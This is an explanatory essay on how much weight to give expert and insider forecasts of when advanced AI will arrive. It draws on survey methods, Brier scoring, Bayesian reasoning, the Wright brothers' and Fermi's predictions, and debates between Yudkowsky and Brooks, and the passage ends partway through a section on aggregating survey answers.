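# How much weight to give expert opinion on the difficulty and timing of AI

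## What is being predicted, and who predicts it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when machines will have some capability, such as doing any job a person can do. A good timeline gives probabilities over a range of years ("10% by 2030, 50% by 2045") instead of a single date. Governments and companies plan around timelines, and published ones differ by decades, so anyone using one has to decide whose to believe.

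A domain expert, meaning someone with professional knowledge of the subject, can still be poor at predicting when the field will reach a goal. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. Timing also depends heavily on non-technical factors. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who polled 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, warned that their respondents were experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and might know little about these factors.

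### Difficulty, speed and date

People often run three questions together: how much work remains before the goal, how fast the field will do that work given its money, computing power and people, and when the goal will be reached. The third answer depends on the first two, and someone who is very good at judging how much work remains can still be very bad at predicting how fast it will be done.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, agree that a machine needs 1,000 more units of work and that their field now does 20 units a year. Ana expects that pace to hold, so she expects the machine in 50 years. Ben expects the pace to double every five years as money comes in. The field would then do 100 units in the first five years, 200 in the next five and 400 in the five after that. The last 300 units, at 160 a year, would take just under two years, so Ben expects the machine in about 17 years. Their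 dates are 33 years apart even though they agree on how hard the machine is to build.

Now suppose both underestimated the job, and it takes 2,000 units. Ana's date slips by 50 years. Ben's slips by less than five, because by the end the field is doing 320 units a year. So in a fast-growing field, even a large mistake about difficulty shifts the date only a little, while a mistake about growth shifts it a lot. Technical knowledge mostly helps in estimating difficulty. Growth depends on investors, chip factories and governments, and a brilliant engineer may know no more about those than a well-read outsider.

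AI researchers seem to agree that much of their field's speed has come from outside it. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, training data, funding or algorithmic progress. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. The answers ranged widely, though, and so many were exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some respondents misunderstood the question.

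A few forecasters publish their judgements of difficulty and speed separately, so readers can see how each affects the predicted date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software work. The forecast relies mainly on the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the difficulty, cutting the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He also raised his estimate of the speed of progress, cutting the time he expected the horizon to take to double from 5.5 months to 4. His median date moved from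 late 2029 to mid-2028.

A rough sum suggests which change did more. The horizon stood at about 1.5 hours that April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That is about twelve doublings short of three working years. Lowering the bar to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or nearly nine months at the old pace. Taking a month and a half off each of twelve doublings saves eighteen months. (The forecasters' own model also lets AI speed up research, so it does not reduce to this arithmetic.)

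By November the speed estimate had changed again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Whether anyone will is also a question about speed, and knowing how neural networks work does not settle it.

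### What counts as arrival

A forecast date also depends on the milestone, which forecasters define differently. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ESPAI says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents leave aside tasks where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury. They judge feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist in this sense while nearly everyone still had a job.

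For the first ESPAI, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the researchers deliberately tightened an older definition, a machine that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Both versions are called HLMI, which is confusing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, at one point attaches the looser wording to dates that ESPAI respondents gave for the stricter one. The main question in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of AI researchers, used a third definition, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

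Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, and here the definitions vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected repeated forecasts since 2025. For its spring 2026 round it described AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

- it beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation;
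- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The forecasting website Metaculus includes robotic skill among its four conditions for AGI. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a March 2025 review from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd calls that definition too strict because it requires robotic skill, and also too loose because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

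The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. ESPAI also has a question on "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median dates for this and for HLMI were almost seventy years apart, although they should be close because occupations are more or less bundles of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

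Some disagreements disappear once it is clear which event each person is predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects jobs or productivity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

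### The people who make the forecasts

AI researchers have supplied the most survey data. Many are specialists, and as Todd points out, someone can publish on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. They also disagree with each other. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Lab staff may have seen things that academics haven't, or people who already expect explosive growth may be more likely to join labs (a selection effect). We can't tell which from these 25 interviews.

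Heads of AI companies see the next generation of systems before almost anyone else. But they also raise money on the promise of those systems, and someone who expected little progress in AI would be unlikely to run an AI company. Their accuracy is also hard to score. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, most well-known people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them.

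Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind know the most about the mind, which AGI would have to match, but there is little survey evidence on their views. ESPAI surveys researchers who publish at AI conferences, and LEAP's experts are mainly AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting draws on too few disciplines and should include cognitive scientists, among others.

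Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. Few of them work on AI. They took part alongside domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants, and about 60 superforecasters sit on the LEAP panel. LEAP also has about 1,400 members of the general public. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, but most of them had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they are probably better informed than the typical member of the public.

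The groups overlap. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Eli Lifland worked on both of the 2026 timeline updates described above and also helps lead Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an unusual interest in AI, so it is not obvious which group to credit when he is right.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecaster requires probability forecasts, which give a number from 0 to 100%, rather than a word like "probably", for a clearly described event by a stated date. With enough of these forecasts, one can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen.

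Calibration is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does pick this up. An event that happens counts as 1, an event that doesn't counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Take a forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens and 30% to something that doesn't:

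(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong scores 1. The "30% every morning" forecaster averages 0.21. A neighbour who says 80% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one averages 0.019, even though she is worse calibrated (it always rains when she says 80%). Squaring the error also removes any reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90%.

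None of this yet works on a forecast for 2050. Unless AGI comes first, a forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 can't be scored until the end of that year. Parts of a timeline can be scored sooner. The 2023 ESPAI respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and at the end of 2027 the 10% forecast will score either 0.01 or 0.81. But one result is weak evidence. If HLMI has not arrived by then, forecasters who said 10% and 1% will both score well, even if the dates by which they give it a 50% chance are half a century apart. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. In practice, researchers have to score people on nearer questions, such as benchmark results and company revenues.

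Reports of timelines often give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which hides the spread. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, the median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so a 26-year window held only half the probability. The institute asked for these dates assuming that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert thought that only 80% likely. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the unconditional chances are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year somewhat later than 2050.

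A single year can also mislead in the other direction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and many readers took the title as the date the group expected. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because most of the probability can fall after the most likely year.

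### Whom to trust

People who have thought about this hold four main views on whose predictions to trust. Some trust those who build AI, because they know the remaining problems firsthand and see new systems early. Some trust those who study minds, because nobody can say how far off human-level intelligence is without knowing what human intelligence involves. Some trust outsiders with good forecasting records, because forecasting is a separate skill and theirs has been tested. Others trust nobody, because they think no one, however expert, can judge how far off an unbuilt technology is.

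## The Wright brothers and the view that no one can judge how far off a technology is

People who trust nobody's timeline usually cite Wilbur Wright first. He knew as much about flying machines as almost anyone alive, yet his prediction of when people would fly was off by 48 years, and he made the flight himself. They argue that if he couldn't judge, no one can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2017 and added a similar story about the physicist Enrico Fermi. Both stories have a basis in fact, but the details weaken them as evidence.

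### What Wilbur said, and when

The Wrights made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, and took up gliding as a sport. In July 1901 they brought their second glider to the dunes near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They had designed it using the air-pressure tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. They calculated that a 17-mile-an-hour wind would hold up the glider and its pilot, together 240 pounds, with the wings tilted only three degrees. Wilbur Wright (1901) reported in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that such a wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. The glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated.

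The glider was also hard to control. In July 1901, after the first day's trials, Wilbur wrote in his diary that it was "less manageable than expected". Flattening the curve of the wings helped, and on 8 August the brothers managed a glide of 389 feet. But then they found that when the pilot twisted the wings to turn one way, the glider sometimes turned the other. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer and a leading authority on attempts at flight, spent a week at the camp and told them that nobody had ever done better. They were still discouraged when they left on 20 August, and Wilbur made his remark to Orville on the way home.

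We know the fifty-year version from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", and added that the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid all predictions since. The evidence is therefore Wilbur's own recollection seven years later, which he told as a joke at his own expense.

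Other versions of the remark exist. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes a later account in which Wilbur says he predicted that men would fly one day, but "not be within our lifetime". The magazine *Flying* dates those recollections to about ten years after the event. Orville remembered his brother saying "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" Mississippi State University suggests that the number grew in the retelling, whereas the National Park Service's *Glider Experiments, 1901* says that Wilbur first said a thousand years and afterwards cut it to fifty. Wilbur was 34 and Orville had just turned 30, so fifty years and "not within our lifetime" mean roughly the same thing, but a thousand years is far longer. Since the brothers' versions differ by a factor of twenty, the remark probably expressed a mood more than an estimate.

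Wilbur's letters from that month don't predict a date for flight. On the day he got home, he wrote to Octave Chanute that the turning problem "completely upsets our theories" and that a return to Kitty Hawk in October was very doubtful (Wright 1901). In his letter of 29 August he complained of "the present muddled state of affairs", but he also included pages of calculations and asked whether another experimenter's old glider still existed, because measurements of a second machine would be so useful. He doesn't sound like someone who expected to wait half a century. But his hopes had never been high. In September 1900, during the first trip to Kitty Hawk, he wrote to his father that he had no strong expectation of solving the problem "at the present time or possibly any time" (reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *Research and Experiment*).

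Four weeks after the journey home, Wilbur lectured to engineers in Chicago and sounded far more hopeful. (He revised the text before it was printed that December, so some of the confidence may date from the revision.) He said that engineers already knew, at least roughly, how to build the wings and the engine. The remaining problem, he said, was balancing and steering, and once someone solved it "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He thought a six-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably do, and he knew of working engines that weighed about half as much for their power. This was a judgement of difficulty, and a good one about the engine, but he couldn't know how quickly he and Orville would do the rest.

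They did it very quickly. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half. By 24 October Wilbur was telling his father that their table would be much more accurate than Lilienthal's. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, some of them over 600 feet, in a new machine with a movable rudder that largely cured the turning problem. In December Wilbur wrote to a friend about an even larger machine for the next year, and said that if all went well "the next step will be to apply a motor". *The Early History of the Airplane* describes the four powered flights they made on 17 December 1903, the first lasting 12 seconds and the last 59.

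Wilbur's despair lasted a year at most. By the end of 1902 the brothers believed, correctly, that they could build a powered machine. The best-informed people in the field went from very wrong two years before powered flight to about right one year before it, because in between they had learned how wings work.

### What other people expected

Two eminent scientists were more pessimistic. The physicist Lord Kelvin refused to join the Aeronautical Society in 1896 because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any flight except ballooning. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in September 1901 that a machine able to carry one man wherever he liked would require "some new metal or some new force".

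That same month, Wilbur told the Chicago engineers that light enough engines already existed. Chanute, introducing him, said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier and now weighed 10, which is a halving about every six years. Newcomb thought weight was a fundamental obstacle when engineers were removing it at a rate he could have looked up. He was still worried about weight in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, though his wording was more careful than his reputation suggests. He said that the pilot's weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle", not that flight was impossible.

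Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built a man-carrying machine with government money, and on 7 October 1903 it fell into the Potomac River. Two days later *The New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a machine that really flew in one million to ten million years. Orville wrote in his diary that same day, "We started assembly today." The *Times* writer was making fun of Langley and can hardly have meant the now famous line as a forecast.

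None of these people was an expert on flight. Kelvin and Newcomb were brilliant in neighbouring subjects but hadn't kept up with work on flight. Rear-Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, is harder to excuse. In December 1901 he saw no basis for "the ardent hopes" that people had for flying machines in war and commerce.

People who built flying machines were often more hopeful. Langley had flown unmanned steam-powered models in 1896. In a magazine article the next year, reprinted in Library of America's *Into the Blue* (2013), he announced that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened". He was right to within a few years, although his own machine failed again on 8 December 1903. Chanute was more cautious. In 1901 he had "some hope" that people would eventually fly for limited purposes, and in November 1903, after another visit to the Wrights' camp, he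 called their new machine the most promising attempt anyone had made.

But builders had also been hopeful much too early. Wright and Wright recall a "high hope that the age of flying was at hand" sometime between 1885 and 1900. It faded after Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up, and after two leading glider pilots died. In 1890 the editors of an engineering magazine were complaining that people had been promising flight "for at least a century".

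The novelist H. G. Wells made one of the better forecasts. He wrote in 1901 that an aeroplane would have flown and landed safely long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950". He was an outsider, but he had followed the work of Langley, Lilienthal and Chanute, and his dates left a wide margin for error.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Nuclear energy is the other standard example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His view was reasonable given the methods he knew. Physicists were firing charged particles at nuclei, but nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

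Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in 1933 and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, and each of those could split another, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard patented the idea but couldn't find an element that behaved this way, and in December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons split uranium, which turned out to be the kind of element Szilard had been looking for.

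Yudkowsky relies on Fermi's case. He writes that in 1939, three years before Fermi oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The number comes from Szilard's recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" early in 1939. By Szilard's account, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, which Rabi replied was not remote if they might die of it.

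Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, but his paraphrase makes Fermi sound more dogmatic than he was, because giving something a 10% chance doesn't rule it out. Fermi was also estimating whether uranium could sustain a reaction at all, not when it would happen. He also tested the idea. By March 1939 his group and Szilard's, both at Columbia University, had found that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, and the first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. His 10% would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, but that is one forecast, and events that a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later estimated nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admitted that he had lost the citation, so it's best to leave that claim out.

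### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful safety work yet, and who assumed there would be a clear sign when it was time to start. He compared this to waiting for a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm works mostly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building, and that no event will do the same for AGI.

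He claims that important inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people closest to them. He thinks an expert who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do this", and that not seeing how feels much the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

One reason he gives is that the date depends on what the leading group knows, and nearly everyone else knows less. The history of flight supports this. In October 1905, almost two years after the first flights, a US Army board told the Wrights that it would take no further action until somebody showed it a machine that could fly level and carry a person.

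Another reason is that people judge difficulty by the tools they have now. In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Wilbur Wright is a good example here too, and this one is better documented than the fifty-year remark. In March 1909, less than five months after telling his Paris audience that he had given up prediction, he told a newspaper that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris. His reason, printed in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, was that no known motor could run for four days without stopping. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in about 33 hours in 1927.

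Yudkowsky also doubts that most people who call AGI distant base the claim on any model of progress. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One doubted that AI would get 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Yudkowsky took the silence as proof that the panel hadn't been forecasting. That seems fair, but the Winograd answer was right, since scores reached about 90% only in 2019, shortly after the two years ended. Someone who knew the field could say something useful about the next two years when asked a precise enough question.

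Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is the first ESPAI, from 2016. Researchers expected a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 121 years, and a 50% chance of HLMI within 44. He concluded that they were making the numbers up. A reader of his essay offered a milder explanation. The people who gave the later date had first answered questions about a series of jobs, each harder to automate than the last, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Even so, question order should not shift a settled view by 77 years.

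Yudkowsky points out that sixty years ago people were already saying "fifty years", and he does not claim that the phrase secretly means "two years". He is nearly as critical of those who say that AGI is close. He also allows that people inside the leading project may see a year or two ahead, about as far as the Wrights did.

### What "decades away" is worth as evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an invention is near (within five years, say) and an 80% chance that it is far. An expert then tells them it is decades away. How far the 20% should fall depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If Yudkowsky is right, experts say "decades away" almost regardless. Let's say they do so 90% of the time when the invention is near and 98% of the time when it is far:

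Near, and the expert says "decades": 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

Far, and the expert says "decades": 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784

Chance that it is near = 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.784) ≈ 19%

The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, and the expert's opinion lowers the chance that the technology is near by about one percentage point. On these numbers the opinion is almost worthless, but it is still very slight evidence that the technology is far off. Expert pessimism would be a reason to expect something soon only if experts said "decades away" more often when it was near than when it was far, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that. People who answer every sceptical expert with "that's what Wilbur Wright said" often make the mistake of treating pessimism as a sign that the technology is near, when the Wright story can only be a reason to disregard the pessimism.

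The result is sensitive to how often experts miss something that is close:

| Experts say "decades" when it is near | Experts say "decades" when it is far | Chance that it is near, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 19% |
| 50% | 98% | 11% |
| 20% | 98% | 5% |

If experts miss half of what is coming, their pessimism still deserves real weight. The stories about Wright and Fermi bear only on the first column, and two stories aren't enough to show whether the figure is 90% or 20%. To find out, someone would have to choose a list of inventions without looking at what the experts had said, and then count how many the experts missed. Systematic studies of old forecasts come closer to this than collections of quotations do.

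Asking more experts helps less than one might think. If ten experts independently said "decades away", the 20% would fall to about 10%, even with the 90% and 98% figures. But experts read the same papers and sit on the same panels, so their agreement may count for little more than one expert's opinion.

The same numbers also apply to optimists. If 10% of experts say "soon" when an invention is near and only 2% say so when it is far, then one expert saying "soon" raises the chance that it is near from 20% to 56%. That would make optimists' opinions very valuable as evidence, but the history of flight suggests that 2% is too low, since people had been promising flight for a century. Early AI researchers were also badly over-optimistic. If 8% of experts say "soon" when the invention is far, one expert saying so raises the chance only to 24%.

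Another problem with learning from famous mistakes is that even a perfect forecaster will make some. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. The average wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the winning roll, so an honest forecaster will look foolish at the end without having done anything wrong. Similarly, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, the average wait is fifty years, but there is a 4% chance that it arrives within two. If a hundred inventors each correctly said "fifty years on average", about four of them would succeed within two years. Those four would end up in books of quotations, and the other 96 would be forgotten. This selection effect could produce several cases like Wilbur Wright's even if experts were excellent forecasters.

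I don't think Wilbur himself was such a forecaster.

### How much flight resembles AI

Flight is easier to recognize than AGI. The Wrights needed a careful definition (a machine carrying a person had to rise under its own power, fly level without slowing and land undamaged), but anyone on the beach could see whether a flight met it. People who disagree about what AGI means could disagree for years about whether it has arrived, and so about who forecast it well.

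The Wrights were also a very small team, and the date of the first flight depended on what two men found out in one autumn. Outsiders had almost nothing to watch. AI companies need huge amounts of chips and electricity, which outsiders can measure, so a forecaster today has more to go on than Newcomb did. But the companies keep their newest systems private, and Yudkowsky's point about the leading group still applies to those systems.

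Trials were also cheap. The brothers could build a new glider every year and test dozens of wing shapes in a few months, which is how the outlook for flight could change so fast from hopeless to nearly solved. Training a leading AI system costs far more, so progress depends more on money and hardware, which are easier to track than new insights. A cheap new idea could still upset an AI forecast, as the wind tunnel upset Wilbur's. But the flight story is better evidence against trusting an expert's intuition than against forecasts built on measured trends, since even in 1901 the trend in engine weight was a better guide than Newcomb's opinion.

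In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue for the opposite conclusion. He compares earlier AI research, from 1956 onwards, to the development of balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the aeroplane in his analogy, and he expects it to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no amount of work on aeroplanes will achieve. That requires rockets, which work on different principles, and he says nobody in AI has invented their equivalent yet.

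Brooks adds that we can't estimate how hard human-level AI will be, because we don't know what the technology will look like. He compares this to not knowing how strong gravity is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have said whether such rockets could reach orbit from our own planet.

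It's odd, then, that Brooks is so sure AGI will take "a long, long time", because if nobody knows how strong the gravity is, it might be weak. Yudkowsky starts from the same ignorance and draws a conclusion that follows much better, that no one can confidently call AGI distant. Brooks says openly that he held his beliefs first and looked for an analogy afterwards. A commenter on his page makes another good objection, that there is little between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful partial abilities between today's AI and a human mind, and building them may teach us how to build the rest.

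Even if we accept the analogy, it doesn't imply very long timelines. People landed on the Moon less than 66 years after the Wrights' first flight. Brooks, writing around 2020, dates deep learning's take-off to about a decade earlier, so the same interval would put human-level AI in the 2070s, within the seven decades he considers too short.

His central claim, that current methods will reach a limit, is at least partly testable. An aeroplane climbs more slowly as the air gets thinner, and if deep learning had a similar ceiling, measured progress should slow as systems approached it. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is evidence against a ceiling close to where AI is now, though a much higher ceiling might not show in the measurements yet.

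## The view that people who build AI know best

People who trust AI builders compare them today to the Wright brothers at the end of 1902. The brothers rightly believed that they could build a powered flying machine, and hardly anyone else thought they could. For the next year, someone who wanted to know when people would fly should have asked them. People who hold this view can admit that AI builders were poor guides ten years ago and still argue that those closest to the work now have information nobody else has.

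### What builders can see

Builders use new systems before anyone else does. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its release, so its staff learned what the model could do months before outsiders did. This head start may be growing. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what companies would do with models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The interviewees thought a release would help competitors, and that serving customers would use up computing power the company needed for research.

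Builders also know which experiments have failed. Companies rarely publish these, so an outsider often can't tell a problem nobody has tried from one that several good teams have failed to solve. Builders also remember which problems went away with more computing power. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs can recall where things stood two and four years ago, and that the arguments people made back then "just turned out to be false". People who have seen several supposed barriers overcome have some reason to doubt claims about a new one.

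Builders also control part of what they are forecasting. A company decides how much of its computing power goes to research, so when its head predicts a year, the prediction is partly a plan. But this control is limited. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating such research, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

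In the interviews by Field and colleagues, most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research by improving current methods, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. One lab researcher said that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that AI would reach 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings.

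Early access to new models is a good reason to listen to builders about the near future, but probably a much weaker reason to accept their long-range forecasts. Someone who has used next year's model knows a lot about next year and something about the year after, but that is little help in judging whether an AI milestone will arrive in 2040 or 2060.

### Whom ESPAI asks

ESPAI is the best evidence on what AI researchers in general expect, but many of the conference authors who answer it work at universities and have probably never used an unreleased frontier model. The survey is therefore a better test of whether knowing the field improves forecasts than of whether working inside a frontier lab does.

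In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. The 2022 invitation went to a random half of them and drew 738 responses (about 17%). For 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. It reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people replied (15%). In a small trial before the main 2023 survey, researchers offered $50 replied much more often than those who weren't, so AI Impacts offered everyone the money. It ran a smaller fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026.

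The survey had a response rate of 15%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do. To reduce that risk, the invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it.

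Some groups were still less likely to answer. Authors with over 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the usual rate, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the usual rate, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for that would make the survey's forecast date slightly earlier. Most of Grace's other checks concern the survey's questions on human extinction, so they are less useful for judging its dates.

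### From answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three points on a timeline. Half of them name the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half get fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and state a probability for each. Separate groups answer the questions about all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (full automation of labour). The raw answers are rarely quoted, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets them out for the 2023 round:

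| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year. It uses a gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three points. Some fits are poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that match all three points exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

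How the curves are combined matters more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 0%, 2%, 5%, 70% and 98%. The average is 35%, but the median is 5% and no one's estimate is close to 35%. Real answers can be this lopsided. For the automation of all occupations, most respondents gave very low chances for 2040 and 2060 while a minority gave high ones, and the answers for 2080 formed one cluster near zero and another near certainty. The averaged curve for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents think full automation will take centuries or never happen.

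An average of probabilities also takes little notice of how extreme a low forecast is. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it is still 5.05%. An alternative is to turn the probabilities into odds, multiply them and take the square root:

10% and 1%: √(1/9 × 1/99) ≈ 1/30, or about 3.2%

10% and 0.1%: √(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 1/95, or about 1.0%

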